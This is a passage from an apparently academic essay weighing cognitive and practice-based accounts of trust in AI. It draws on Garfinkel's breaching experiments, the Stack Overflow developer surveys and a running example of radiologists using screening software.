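In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen allows that people can trust in others' goodwill, but describes another form of trust as well. Someone trusts in this sense when she relies on a thing and has stopped asking whether it will do its job. She is disposed to accept immediately that it will, and to deflect questions about whether she should accept this. A climber who trusts her rope puts its reliability out of her mind. Someone who trusts her online calendar goes to whatever event it lists. People can even trust the ground under their feet.

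Reliance does not require the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen associates with trust, because a climber can rely on a rope and worry about it all the way up. Nguyen treats distrust as a disposition to keep questioning. Between trust and distrust is a neutral state in which a person is open to questions but doesn't seek them out. Nguyen thinks people need the unquestioning attitude because they couldn't get much done while checking everything they depend on. It lets them treat other people and things almost as parts of themselves, but it also leaves them vulnerable. A violinist whose bow fails in the middle of a concert probably feels more than disappointment, even if "betrayal" is too strong a word.

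This account treats trust as a mental state, but it does not require the trustee to be an agent or the trustor to deliberate. Unlike Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, it therefore allows that the radiologist who joined last month and copies her colleagues may trust the software. The test is how she responds to a doubt, such as a colleague's remark that the marks have been worse since the last update. If the radiologist brushes this aside, she has the second disposition. If she says "Let's look", she was probably following a habit. So not thinking about the software while following a routine does not by itself show that she has no attitude to it.

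Nguyen's account also has awkward results. It counts Kant's neighbours as trusting him once they stop wondering whether he will appear. A consultant may trust a trainee but still read all the trainee's reports because the rules require it. This looks like a counterexample, though Nguyen could say that the consultant checks the reports without questioning the trainee. An unquestioning attitude fits badly with Lee and See's aim of calibration, since a person who deflects questions about a system will be slow to notice that it has got worse.

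### Using what one does not trust

Recent work on students and programmers suggests how people come to rely on things they do not trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering topics, one written by a human and one by an AI. Some of the explanations were deliberately wrong. The students saw the pairs first without labels, then with correct labels and with swapped ones, in varying order. They chose the explanation they preferred, rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and explained their reasons.

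The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI because the staff had experience and knew the subject. But the students avoided asking them for help, for fear of seeming incompetent or being a nuisance. They expected AI to make mistakes and used it anyway, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning.

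Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently, but eight interviews are limited evidence for this. They did not observe whom the students asked for help outside the interview, so "reliance" here is what students reported. It also seems to mean turning to a source for help, and a student can ask an AI a question without acting on the answer. It is also unclear whether the students trusted their teachers in every respect. Pal and colleagues follow Mayer and colleagues in defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. A student who trusts a teaching assistant's knowledge but won't reveal her ignorance to him is unwilling to be vulnerable to his opinion of her. Part of the apparent gap between trust and reliance may therefore be a gap between two kinds of trust in the same person.

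Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which summarises the question-and-answer site's yearly survey of programmers, reports that use of AI tools kept growing while trust in their output fell. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), the 2025 edition drew 49,009 responses from 166 countries between 29 May and 23 June. Of those who answered, 84 per cent used AI tools or planned to, up from 76 per cent a year earlier. Daily users made up 47.1 per cent and weekly users another 17.7 per cent. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports that the share who did not trust the accuracy of AI output rose from 31 to 46 per cent. Accounts differ on how many did trust it. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* gives 33 per cent, down from 43, and Jeffrey's *Software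 developers use AI more than ever, but trust it less* gives 29 per cent, down from 40.

Among respondents, 64.8 per cent used AI at least weekly and 46 per cent did not trust its accuracy. These figures add up to 110.8 per cent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least about 11 per cent of them must have done both. The true share could be much higher.

The trend over time is less certain. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers in general, and that in 2025 the question about use changed from yes or no to how often. Growing use could also lower trust. In Lee and See's loop, people who use a system more see more of its errors, so their trust falls, but they may keep using it because it saves time or their employer expects them to.

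People can also use a tool without relying on it to be right. A programmer who asks an AI for code and then tests every line relies on it for a first draft but may rely very little on its accuracy. Ferrario and Nguyen would both say that she relies on the tool with little trust. Baier's and Hawley's accounts are harder to apply because the survey asked about accuracy, not goodwill or commitments. It measured something closer to the rational prediction that Ryan does not consider trust.

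The interviews and the survey show that heavy use is poor evidence of trust, and that a person can think well of a source and still avoid it. They do not show that trust has no effect on reliance. Among programmers with the same deadlines and tools, those who trust AI more may still check its code less, but neither the interviews nor the survey tested this. The gap between trust and reliance also does not by itself favour the practice-based account. The students turned to AI partly because of their circumstances, such as the hour of the night, but a student who avoids a teaching assistant for fear of looking stupid is acting on a state of mind, even if that state is not trust.

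## Trust as a practice

The practice-based account begins with things that people can only do together, such as playing a game, holding a conversation or reading a mammogram as one of two readers. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel gave the account its earliest form. He founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make everyday activities orderly and recognisable to one another. In *A Conception of, and Experiments with, "Trust"*, Garfinkel (1963) asked how one could leave people in an ordinary situation unable to understand what was going on. His answer was to break the trust the situation depends on, and he looked for that trust first in games.

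### What makes a game the game it is

In noughts and crosses, two players take turns to put a mark in an empty cell of a three-by-three grid. Garfinkel calls rules like these basic rules and says a player has three expectations about them: that she will follow them whatever she happens to want, that they bind her opponent in the same way, and that her opponent expects the same of her. He calls these expectations constitutive, because a set of rules makes up a game only when players attach them to it. Players also have preference rules, such as starting in the centre, which they can ignore and still be playing noughts and crosses. They are no longer playing it if they break a basic rule, for example by taking two turns running.

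Basic rules also determine what a movement counts as. Bridge players see an opponent play the ace of spades, while someone who doesn't know the game would see her put a piece of card on the table.

Garfinkel then says that people trust each other when constitutive expectations govern how they deal with their surroundings. A player who trusts her opponent takes the basic rules for granted as defining their situation, and tries to act accordingly. She need not like her opponent or think him honest in other matters. Garfinkel sees no need to look inside the skull, where he says there is nothing of interest but brains, even though "expectation" sounds like a word for a state of mind. *Social Beings and Social Actions* (Jarske, 2016), a thesis on Garfinkel's idea of trust, quotes his explanation that saying a player assumes that turns alternate means the same as saying that this sequence governs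 her actions.

In the breast screening clinic, an entry by the second reader counts as a second reading only if she has judged the images herself. The colleague who copied the first reader's decisions filled in the form but broke this basic rule of double reading, so her entries did not count as second readings. Hawley's account explains why the radiologist may feel betrayed. On Garfinkel's account, double reading itself had also stopped, although nobody had noticed.

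Jarske describes something similar in a card game with friends. She had misunderstood a rule, and the players kept taking turns without the game progressing. When they discovered the mistake, one player remarked that the game had been dead for a while. Until then, everyone had taken for granted that the others were playing by the same rules. This suggests that Garfinkel's definition combines what each player takes for granted with what the players actually do, although the two can differ.

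### Spoiling noughts and crosses

Garfinkel tested his idea with what later writers call a breaching experiment, which deliberately breaks a rule that people take for granted. Sixty-seven of his students each played noughts and crosses with at least three people, who ranged from young children to adults in their sixties and from family members to strangers. The student invited the other person to go first. After that person made a mark, the student rubbed it out, redrew it in another cell and added his own mark, trying to give no sign that this was unusual. He then recorded what the other person said and did, and found out how she had understood the move.

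Of the 253 people, 240 reacted in some way, and 197 immediately asked for an explanation or challenged the student. Garfinkel graded how disturbed each person was. He counted people as severely disturbed only if they showed several reactions, including surprise, bewilderment, and either suspicion or a demand for an explanation. For 247 of the people, he then compared this grade with how they had made sense of the move.

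| How the person understood the move | People | Little or no disturbance | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As part of a new game | 30 | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| As a joke, a trick or some unknown game | 114 | 31% | 40% | 29% |
| As cheating at noughts and crosses | 103 | 19% | 31% | 50% |

Players who held on to the rules of noughts and crosses were the most disturbed by the move, while those who decided they were now playing a different game took it calmly. Garfinkel concludes that a breach causes most confusion when someone tries to fit it into an order that has no place for it. He wanted to show that this confusion comes from the breach itself and not from people's personalities. Breaking a rule severely upset a third of the players, although hardly anyone holds the rules of noughts and crosses sacred. This counts against the view, held by many sociologists of his time, that social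 order depends on how sacred people hold its rules to be.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the figures. The students knew its purpose and reported on their own opponents, and the same reports were used to judge both how disturbed the opponents were and how they understood the move. Some students asked opponents how they had understood it only after revealing the trick. Opponents who were already annoyed may have been more likely to call the move cheating, so their disturbance may partly explain their interpretation. Garfinkel also says that disturbance did not depend on age, but 49 per cent of children aged 5 to 11 were severely disturbed, compared with 28 per cent of adults aged 18 to 35. His test result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the difference may well be real.

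Garfinkel was cautious about extending the result to everyday life. A game ends at a known point, and its players know the basic rules beforehand and can leave. Many of the adults abandoned the game without harming their relationship with the student. But even games depend on more than their written rules. In several games of chess, Garfinkel swapped identical pieces, leaving the position unchanged, before making his move. His opponents objected that he was spoiling the game but could not say which rule he had broken. He suggests that every list of basic rules ends with an unwritten "and so on", and that games resemble everyday life in this way.

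Garfinkel found that outside games, even small breaches, such as saying "hello" at the end of a conversation, could cause anxiety and anger. *Constitutive Practices and Garfinkel's Notion of Trust* (Watson, 2009) describes a student who tried to bargain in a shop with fixed prices. Another student, when an acquaintance mentioned a flat tyre, asked what he meant and kept pressing the point. Two people can talk about a flat tyre only if each takes for granted that the other knows what one is.

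### What each party must do

Watson draws on Garfinkel's work to set out four conditions that everyone in a shared practice must meet. They must understand that they are engaged in the same practice, be competent to perform it, actually perform it competently, and assume all this of the others. This trust is limited to the practice. The first reader has to trust her colleague to read mammograms as a reader should, and her colleague has to trust her in the same way. Neither has to trust the other with money or secrets.

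Watson thinks that most social scientists have changed the subject by treating trust as something else, such as an attitude, a choice or a response to risk, which a person can have more or less of. His main example is the sociologist James Coleman, who treats trusting someone as a bet. If p is the chance that the trustee will prove trustworthy, G what the trustor gains if so, and L what she loses if not, she should trust when

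pG > (1 − p)L.

Watson prints a garbled version of this inequality, but his objection doesn't depend on it. Suppose the radiologist thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that her colleague's reading is sound. Accepting a sound reading would save her time worth 1 unit, but accepting an unsound one would do 20 units of harm. The expected gain is 0.9 and the expected loss is 2, so she should not accept the reading unchecked.

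Watson argues that getting such numbers already requires some trust. Before the radiologist can estimate how often her colleague is right, she must see the colleague's entries as readings, made by someone who knows what a mammogram is and is trying to do the same job. Without that trust, she would have marks on a form but no information about her colleague. Watson also argues that people who had to decide afresh each time whether to trust would never get anything done. His argument is persuasive against the idea that all trust results from calculation. It does not show that nobody calculates, and Watson accepts that something people call trust sometimes results from reasoning.

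Watson's examples of trust include a line of fast traffic on a motorway. Each driver relies on the others to keep to a common speed and distance without braking suddenly, and the closer together they drive, the more evident their trust becomes. Yet they also watch each other constantly. For Ferrario, more monitoring means less trust, but Watson sees monitoring as part of how drivers maintain trust, which they can withdraw at any moment.

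Watson also wants researchers to look at how people use the word "trust". In one of his transcripts, a police officer at a corruption tribunal says that a certain man couldn't be trusted, and the lawyer immediately tries to establish what the man couldn't be trusted to do. In another, a former motorcycle racing champion says that a rider whose machine has just broken down has to trust what is around him, because anyone with "the slightest negative attitude" may as well forget about winning. Watson uses this remark against Coleman, since the champion mixes good reasons for trusting the team with something close to a leap of faith. But the champion also speaks of trust as an attitude, so ordinary usage also gives some support to the cognitive account.

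### Practical trust

Garfinkel mostly describes trust as a background condition, already in place when an activity begins. Watson credits the sociologist Esther González-Martínez with a more local idea, "practical trust", which she developed by studying court hearings that decide whether a case needs a trial. *Practical TRUST*, an abstract for a 2018 sociology congress, describes how people act in trust by making what they are doing visible to one another as they do it. This trust requires no "particular cognitive basis", and people keep producing it as the action develops, using whatever is at hand, rather than granting it once and for all beforehand.

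Suppose two readers disagree about a mammogram and look at it together. One points to a patch of tissue and says it was not there three years ago. The other brings up the earlier image, agrees that the patch is new, and asks about its edge. Each remark lets the other reader see what the speaker is doing and how to continue. If this goes on, they are acting in practical trust, whether one of them admires the other's judgement, doubts it or has never thought about it. A researcher could study their trust by recording the conversation and examining how each remark responds to the one before, without asking either reader to rate it.

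### Trust as a way of living with complexity

The account also draws on sociological theory about whole societies. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose 1968 book on trust appeared in English in *Trust and Power* (1979), argued that trust reduces complexity. The future holds more possibilities than anyone can consider, and trust lets people act as if some of them will not happen. A woman who goes for breast screening does not work out the chances that the X-ray machine is faulty, that the reader is exhausted or that someone has confused her images with another woman's. If she tried to settle all such questions first, she would never go.

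Luhmann thought that in modern societies much of this trust is in systems. People accept money, for example, without knowing anything about those who issue it. Trust in a system includes trust that its internal controls work. The woman cannot check the software, and the radiologist probably can't either, but both can count on the clinic to run its audits and follow up its interval cancers.

Watson objects that Luhmann defines trust by its function and so overlooks how it varies between situations. This criticism of his method is fair, because Luhmann explains why trust is useful to the woman but says little about what the staff do on a particular morning that lets her keep trusting them.

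In "Trust as a Social Reality" (1985), the American sociologists J. David Lewis and Andrew Weigert took up Luhmann's idea. They argued that trust belongs to groups and continuing relationships, and only in a derived sense to individuals, since a person who lived alone would have no use for it. In their view, trust still has cognitive, emotional and behavioural sides, but members of a group sustain it together because each person's willingness to trust depends partly on seeing that others trust too. The radiologist who joined the clinic last month finds such trust already there. Her colleagues act as if the software's marks are worth a look and the audit will expose careless reading. By doing the same, she helps sustain this trust before she has formed an opinion.

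### People and things

Neither Luhmann nor Lewis and Weigert gave much attention to tools, so this part of the account comes from research on technology at work. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people trying to use a photocopier with a built-in help system. Its designers had assumed that users would follow a plan, but the machine could detect only a few user actions, such as pressing a button. When users misunderstood an instruction, the machine often went on as though they had followed it. Suchman concluded that a plan is a resource people use to work out what to do, and does not determine what they do. Similarly, a screening protocol cannot specify in advance how to interpret every faint mark.

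Wanda Orlikowski, who studies organisations, went further in "Sociomaterial Practices" (2007), arguing that the social and the material are inseparable in practice. In web search, one of her examples, the results a person sees depend on software and hardware, but also on the links millions of people have put on their pages, the engineers who adjust the ranking, and the words the person types.

People who call a radiologist and her software inseparable mean that what each of them is and does at work depends on the other and on the arrangement that connects them. In the Swedish trial, a score in the top 1 per cent normally meant recall. In another clinic, the same score might mean only that a second person should read the images. The same software would then be doing a different job, and a radiologist who was happy to rely on it for one job might refuse to rely on it for the other. A question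 about how much she trusts the software therefore needs to specify its role.

This much is hard to deny. Orlikowski's claim can also mean that people and things have no fixed properties apart from the practices they take part in, which is much more doubtful. For example, software has a success rate on a given set of test images regardless of which forms a clinic uses. Little of the later research on AI and trust seems to depend on this second reading.

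### Giving accounts in the clinic

Anne Rawls, a sociologist who edited much of Garfinkel's work, connects the study of games with that of workplaces. In *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, she attributes to him the view that people doing technical work can understand each other only if they constantly orient to constitutive expectations. Researchers who observed such work then asked how people show that they meet these expectations. Karen Clarke and others argued in 2006 that people must keep showing in their daily work that they are trustworthy. In breast screening, for example, the radiographer who takes the images notes how she set up the machine and what the woman told her. The first person to read the images may add a comment for the second. These notes help the next person see that a competent colleague has done the job properly, and the staff must write new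 ones for each woman.

Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, brought this approach to AI. They argue that most work on trustworthy AI covers only one user and one system, and so leaves out how people in an organisation are accountable to each other and to the organisation. They distinguish three kinds of account, meaning ways people make their actions understandable.

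A formal account, such as a set of minutes or a written explanation, stays the same from one situation to another. A completed screening form is a formal account because people who were not present can consult it later. Such accounts are easy to keep and reproduce, but hard to adapt to what a particular reader needs to know.

People fit a situated account to the occasion and the person receiving it. They may give one to answer a question, to prevent a misunderstanding they expect, or to comment on their work as they do it. At a meeting to plan a patient's cancer treatment, for instance, a pathologist may explain an unusual laboratory result that puzzles a surgeon. If the surgeon still looks puzzled, the pathologist can try again in different words.

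Natural accountability requires no explanation, because everyone present can see what is going on. In the meetings that Procter and his co-authors observed, the clinician gave the patient's history, then the radiologist spoke, then the pathologist, and nobody had to justify this order. Following Watson, Procter and his co-authors locate trust in the background expectations that let people do without explanations.

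These kinds overlap. A first reader writes her comment on the screening form for another trained reader, so even this formal account is partly situated. Garfinkel and his colleague Egon Bittner found something similar in the 1950s in the records of a Californian psychiatric clinic. Many files lacked information that a statistician would want, but staff who knew the patients, the clinic's procedures and the people who wrote the notes could read them as an adequate record of what the clinic had undertaken to do for each patient.

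AI systems can most easily give formal accounts, such as a map of the parts of an image that most affected a score. Procter and his co-authors suggest that natural accountability might be the ideal. They also contrast clinical AI with programs that recommend products. A shopper seldom has to justify a purchase, but a radiologist who acts on the software's mark must be able to justify the recall, and her own trustworthiness is at stake. If the software gives no reason for the mark, she has to find one herself.

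### Three claims about practices

Writers who say that trust is a matter of practice may be making any of three claims. The *influence claim* is that practices affect how much people trust. The *relational claim* is that trust belongs to relations that extend beyond one user and one system. The *non-mental claim* is that trust is not a mental state.

Lee and See accept the influence claim, which is entirely compatible with the cognitive account.

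Lewis and Weigert make the relational claim, as do Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield when they argue that organisational accountability shapes how people reason about and trust AI. Procter and Rouncefield make it again when they later describe trust as a "socio-material relation". On this view, trust can still include attitudes. The readers in a clinic might each have opinions of the software, of one another and of the audit, and their trust might consist of these opinions and the routines that support them. Luhmann is harder to place because he extends the trustee to a whole system but allows the truster to be an individual.

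Watson comes closest to claiming that trust is not a state of mind. He complains that later writers turned Garfinkel's condition for shared action into an attitude, and he praises Garfinkel for starting to move away from the language of psychology. Garfinkel's remark about the skull also suggests this view. Yet both men still say that people *expect*, *understand* and *assume* things, which are ordinary words for states of mind. *Practical TRUST* makes the slightly weaker claim that trust needs no particular cognitive basis. Trust might still need some cognitive basis, just as a chair needs some material but not wood in particular.

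Burns and colleagues reject the idea of trust as an "individual cognitive disposition". They could be objecting to "individual", to "cognitive" or to both. If they object only to "individual", they are making the relational claim. Their phrase "situated sociotechnical accomplishment" fits any of these readings.

The radiologist who joined last month shows how the claims differ. She has no opinion of the software, but she reads as her colleagues do and treats their entries as competent readings. On the influence claim alone, the clinic's routine may lead her to trust the software, but it has not done so yet. On the relational claim, she already has a part in the trust that connects the readers, the software and the audit, and any opinion she forms may become part of that trust. On the non-mental claim, she trusts by taking part competently and treating the others as doing the same, and any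 opinion she later forms of the software is not trust.

Garfinkel's experiment cannot distinguish between the relational and the non-mental claims. If a player's trust had been a belief that her opponent would follow the rules, she would have been just as bewildered to see her mark moved.

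## Arguments over whether trust is in the mind

A player's bewilderment at a moved mark fits either account of trust, so supporters of each account need other arguments. Those who see trust as a practice argue from routine, the object of trust, and accountability. Those who see it as a state of mind argue from compelled use, differences between individuals, and the need to say that some trust is mistaken.

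### Acting without a judgement

The argument from routine is about people who have stopped thinking about a system they use.

1. In settled use, people act on a system's output without forming any judgement of the system.
2. They nevertheless trust the system.
3. Their trust therefore cannot be a judgement of the system.
4. What remains is the way they regularly act, so their trust consists in that.

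*Trust-Affording Action* (Rannisto and Vainionpää, 2025) offers some evidence for the first premise. Between 2020 and 2023, the researchers collected diaries and interviews from 15 Finnish citizens, not all of whom took part throughout, about a Covid-19 contact-tracing app, a bank's AI service and imagined uses of AI in social security. Participants often struggled to say whether they trusted AI at all. A retired teacher said that "when things go well, you don't need to think about these things". The researchers call this "quiet trust" and found that it becomes active when something goes wrong. One mother noticed that the game *Pokémon Go*, which places cartoon creatures in a phone's camera view, kept focusing on her home instead of the creature. She began to wonder where the pictures went, and from then on made her child either point the phone at a white wall or let her do the task herself.

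People who can't describe a judgement may still have made one, so these interviews support the premise only weakly. But a defender of the cognitive account can accept the premise and still reject the conclusion, because an attitude can be a standing disposition rather than a passing thought. Someone can believe for years that her bank is honest and hardly ever think about it. Her belief shows when a friend asks about the bank or a payment goes missing. Nguyen's unquestioning attitude is a disposition of this kind.

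The practice theorist can then ask how such a disposition differs from the pattern of conduct. If the only evidence that the radiologist is disposed to accept the software's marks is that she regularly accepts them, the disposition is just another name for what she does and explains nothing.

One answer is that a disposition also concerns what would happen in conditions that have not arisen, as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Two radiologists may have identical records even though one would investigate a rumour that the software had got worse and the other would ignore it. A practice theorist could reply that a practice also includes what its members would do if something went wrong. The disposition then seems to belong to the clinic if everyone there would investigate because a procedure requires it, and to the individual radiologists if they would differ and each would take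 her own tendency to another job. Rannisto and Vainionpää don't choose between the clinic and the individual. They locate quiet trust in habits of action, which they regard as both bodily and socially formed.

The argument from routine therefore counts against the view that trusting always involves a decision, but not against the view that trust is a lasting attitude, which most defenders of the cognitive account hold.

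### What people count on

The Finnish interviews also lend support to the argument from the object.

1. People who seem to trust an AI system are really counting on an arrangement of colleagues, checks and institutions.
2. Such an arrangement consists in how people and things work together.
3. Trust in the system therefore consists in how people and things work together, and is not a state of mind.

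When Finland launched its contact-tracing app, participants paid more attention to who was behind it than to the app. One said that if Kela, the social insurance institution, used AI, it should be trustworthy in principle, because Kela belongs to the government. Another would trust Kela with AI more than she would trust a new company with it. Rannisto and Vainionpää also cite a government agency's 2023 survey in which only 15 per cent of Finns trusted AI services. Yet the app had been among the most widely adopted of its kind in the world, relative to population. This contrast is what one would expect if people were trusting the health authorities, though the survey came three years after the launch and asked about AI services in general, so it does not show that users distrusted the app.

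Lancaster University's *Configuring ethical AI in healthcare* makes the same point about doctors. Patients trust their health to "the one who wears the stethoscope", not to whichever person is in the consulting room. Medical schools, regulators, instruments and bodies of knowledge support the doctor who wears it.

The first premise seems true of many people. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because what people trust is different from what their trust is. Someone's fear of a crowd, for example, is a state of mind even though it is about a crowd.

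One reply is that patients know too little about the arrangement to have an attitude towards it. The woman who comes for screening, for example, has probably never heard of interval-cancer reviews. This reply is weak because people often have attitudes towards things they can barely describe. The participant who mentioned Kela's owner could have an attitude towards Kela without knowing how it handles appeals.

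The practice theorist has a better reply when the trustor is a member of staff. The radiologist's own reading is one of the checks, so she is part of what she trusts. If she stopped reading carefully because she thought the arrangement was sound, it would become less sound. Her trust in the clinic is therefore hard to separate from doing her share of its work. Still, she can have an opinion of the clinic, including her own part in it, and that opinion is distinct from her work even though each affects the other. The argument from the object supports asking people about more than the software, but it doesn't justify dropping questions about their attitudes.

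### Having to answer for it

The argument from accountability turns on changes in what a professional has to justify.

1. What a professional must answer for can change while her estimate of a system's accuracy stays the same.
2. When this happens, her trust in the system can change.
3. Her trust is therefore not just her estimate of the system's accuracy.
4. What changed was how her organisation asks for and gives accounts, so her trust lies at least partly in that practice.

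Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) give an example in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that fits the first premise. An AI recommends how to divide up work among staff. In one arrangement, the staff can question its recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the recommendations take effect by default, and staff must justify overriding them. The AI has the same capabilities in both arrangements but more influence in the second.

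Suppose the screening clinic makes a similar change and asks readers for a written reason whenever they pass over an area the software has marked. The radiologist thinks the software is as accurate as it was last month, but she now recalls more of the women whose images it marks. This example gives the second premise little support, because few people would say that she trusts the software more, even though she relies on it more. Yasseri and colleagues would say that the software's authority has increased, meaning the decision rights and expectations of compliance that the organisation attaches to its output.

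A change in the other direction suits the argument better, since clinicians have to justify acting on an AI's output, as Procter and colleagues stress. Suppose the clinic starts asking the radiologist to explain borderline recalls to a meeting of surgeons and pathologists. She used to rely on the software's score, but it comes with no reason she could give the meeting, so she now ignores it in borderline cases. It is natural to say that she no longer trusts the software for this work, even though she thinks it is as accurate as ever.

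One objection is that perceived risk already explains this. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person acts on her trust only if it outweighs the risk she sees. The meeting has made following the score seem riskier to her, because she might look foolish, so she follows it less even though her trust is the same. This explanation relies only on her trust and her perception of risk, which are both states of mind.

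The practice theorist can reply that risk is the wrong description of what has changed. The radiologist's difficulty is that a bare score does not count as a reason in the meeting, whether or not she expects punishment or embarrassment. Research on an earlier screening aid, quoted by Procter and colleagues, describes readers as having to "repair" what the machine shows, which means turning a mark into something a competent reader can defend. A program that also displayed the woman's previous mammogram might make this repair much easier without being more accurate.

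The cognitive theorist should probably concede part of the argument, but not her main point. She can say that the radiologist has two attitudes, trusting the software to find suspicious areas but not to supply reasons. This is better than treating every demand of the organisation as another risk, because "perceived risk" would then fit any result and so explain nothing. The argument therefore establishes its third step, that trust is more than an estimate of accuracy, but its fourth step goes too far. The second premise also has little direct evidence. Procter and colleagues observed mammogram readers and treatment meetings. Such observation can show how staff justify decisions to one another, but it can hardly establish on its own that someone's estimate of accuracy stayed constant while her trust changed.

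### Following a system one distrusts

Defenders of the cognitive account can turn the organisation's power over its staff into an argument of their own.

1. A worker can follow a protocol as competently as her colleagues and still distrust the system it tells her to use.
2. If trust consisted in taking part in a practice, she would trust the system.
3. Trust therefore does not consist in taking part in a practice.

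Yasseri and colleagues accept the first premise. They note that an employer may require people to follow a system they distrust, and that people may trust a system's advice without accepting its right to determine what they do. People's conduct can also differ from their opinions when nobody compels them. In a cross-cultural study by Everett and colleagues, not yet peer-reviewed, people said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human ones but changed their judgements about equally after advice from either.

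The practice theorist will object that distrustful workers seldom take part in quite the same way as trusting ones. The mother who distrusted *Pokémon Go* let her child keep playing, but her distrust showed in how they played. Office workers can act on their distrust more subtly. The sociologist Egon Bittner wrote of "gambits of compliance", by which members of an organisation justify what they do in terms that any other member would accept. A radiologist who distrusts the software might often override it, each time entering a reason that satisfies the rules. If so, someone who watched closely enough could detect her distrust from her work alone.

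But the protocol may not allow this. If it dictates whom to recall, she might show her distrust only at lunch, when she complains about the software to a friend. The practice theorist can reply that complaining is a practice too, but must still explain what connects the complaint with her work. The simplest explanation is that she has the same low opinion of the software in both places.

This is the best of the three arguments for the cognitive account. It shows that compliance is not trust. It does not refute the weaker, relational claim that trust extends beyond one user and one system, because a relational theorist can include the radiologist's low opinion of the software in a description of the clinic. It also makes sense to say that the clinic trusts the software even though the radiologist doesn't, but this describes the clinic's policy, not whether any of its staff think the policy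 is wise.

### Same clinic, different readers

The differences between users that helped the cognitive account explain reliance also supply an argument about what trust is.

1. People who share a practice can differ in how much they trust the same system.
2. Whatever they share cannot by itself account for the difference.
3. Their trust therefore lies in something that belongs to each of them, such as an attitude.

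The first premise has plenty of support. One of Everett and colleagues' six principles is that trust in AI varies between individuals, and they add that people disagree even about a system's accuracy, which seems objective.

Practices vary, however. First and second readers do different jobs, and one radiologist may sit beside a colleague who helped choose the software while another works alone in the evenings. Some differences between people will turn out to be differences in their working situations. An electrician in the Finnish study also described variation that individual attitudes explain poorly. He and a workmate had discussed people who worried that the contact-tracing app would spy on them but carried a smartphone everywhere. If these people had a settled attitude to surveillance, it seems to have depended heavily on which technology was involved, and the phone had been part of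 their routine for years.

Two readers with the same job, shift and training may still treat the marks differently, so position can't explain everything. Watson would object that an attitude is not what Garfinkel meant by trust. In Garfinkel's sense, both readers trust, because both treat double reading as binding and each other as competent. They differ only in their confidence in the software, which is separate from trust in this sense.

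A defender of the cognitive account can accept this without giving up much, because confidence in the software, whatever one calls it, still varies, belongs to individuals and helps to explain what they do. But a difference between individuals need not be a difference in attitude. People who share a practice also differ in skill and handwriting, and neither is an attitude. Researchers would have to show that opinions, rather than skill or habit, explain why people treat the marks differently.

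### When a whole practice is wrong

The argument from warrant concerns the difference between trusting something and being right to trust it.

1. A settled practice can rely on a system that does not deserve it.
2. In such a case, we need to be able to say that trust in the system is misplaced.
3. We can say this only if trust is one thing and trustworthiness another.
4. The cognitive account keeps them apart, because an attitude belongs to the trustor and trustworthiness to the trustee.
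5. An account that finds trust in the practice has no standard outside the practice by which to call it misplaced.

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of research on programmers' use of AI, presents the fourth premise as a point of agreement between philosophy and psychology. This somewhat overstates the agreement, since the philosopher Ferrario treats trust as a property of reliance. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) examines when people have good reason to trust an AI with a particular task.

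The argument's weak point is the fifth premise, because practices have their own standards. A second reader who copies the first is doing double reading badly, and her colleagues can say so. The clinic also compares each reader with her peers once a year, so it can detect a reader who recalls too few women.

Such internal standards do not always reveal misplaced trust. Suppose the software leaves a certain type of tumour unmarked, and every reader in the region has come to look less carefully at unmarked images. Each of them misses 3 in 10 of these tumours. Comparing readers with their peers reveals no problem because they all have the same miss rate, even though their trust in the software is misplaced.

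The mistake comes to light when the tumours appear later as interval cancers. A practice theorist can appeal to these cancers as readily as anyone else, and say that trust is misplaced when a practice treats a system's output as fit for a purpose when it is not. The cognitive theorist needs the same outside facts, because forty radiologists who share a false belief are no better informed than one. The argument therefore shows that a system's trustworthiness must not depend on whether people trust it, but it leaves open whether trust is a state of mind or a practice.

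The fact that people can be wrong about whether a system is trustworthy counts against one version of the practice-based account. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* rejects the idea that trustworthiness is a property that systems can have by meeting legal, ethical and technical standards, and treats it instead as a relation that people "do or experience". If trustworthiness were only that, people who all had a good experience of a system could not be wrong about its trustworthiness.

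### Causing trust and being trust

Several of these arguments make the same mistake of drawing conclusions about what trust is from what produces it. Philosophers distinguish what causes a thing from what constitutes it, or makes it the thing it is. Good training causes a colleague to read mammograms well, while judging the images for herself constitutes her second reading.

The two relations differ in whether something else could have produced the same trust. If the yearly audit only causes the radiologist to trust the software, a persuasive salesman could in principle have produced the same trust in a clinic without audits. But if the audit is part of her trust, he could not have, however similar the result felt to her.

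The argument from accountability fails this test. Its evidence is that trust changes when the organisation asks for different accounts, but this would also be true if those demands merely caused her attitude to change. The argument from the object tends to fail in the same way. Lancaster University describes people, materials, technologies and regulators as working together to "enable and foster" trust between doctors and patients. Enabling and fostering are ways of causing, so someone who thought that trust was entirely in the patient's head could accept this description.

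Those who hold the cognitive view make a similar error. They infer that readers' attitudes are their trust because those attitudes help to explain how often readers follow the marks. But this shows only that attitudes are among the causes of reliance. The arguments from routine and from compelled use are better constructed, whatever their other faults, because the first relies on proposed cases of trust without a judgement and the second on proposed cases of the practice without trust.

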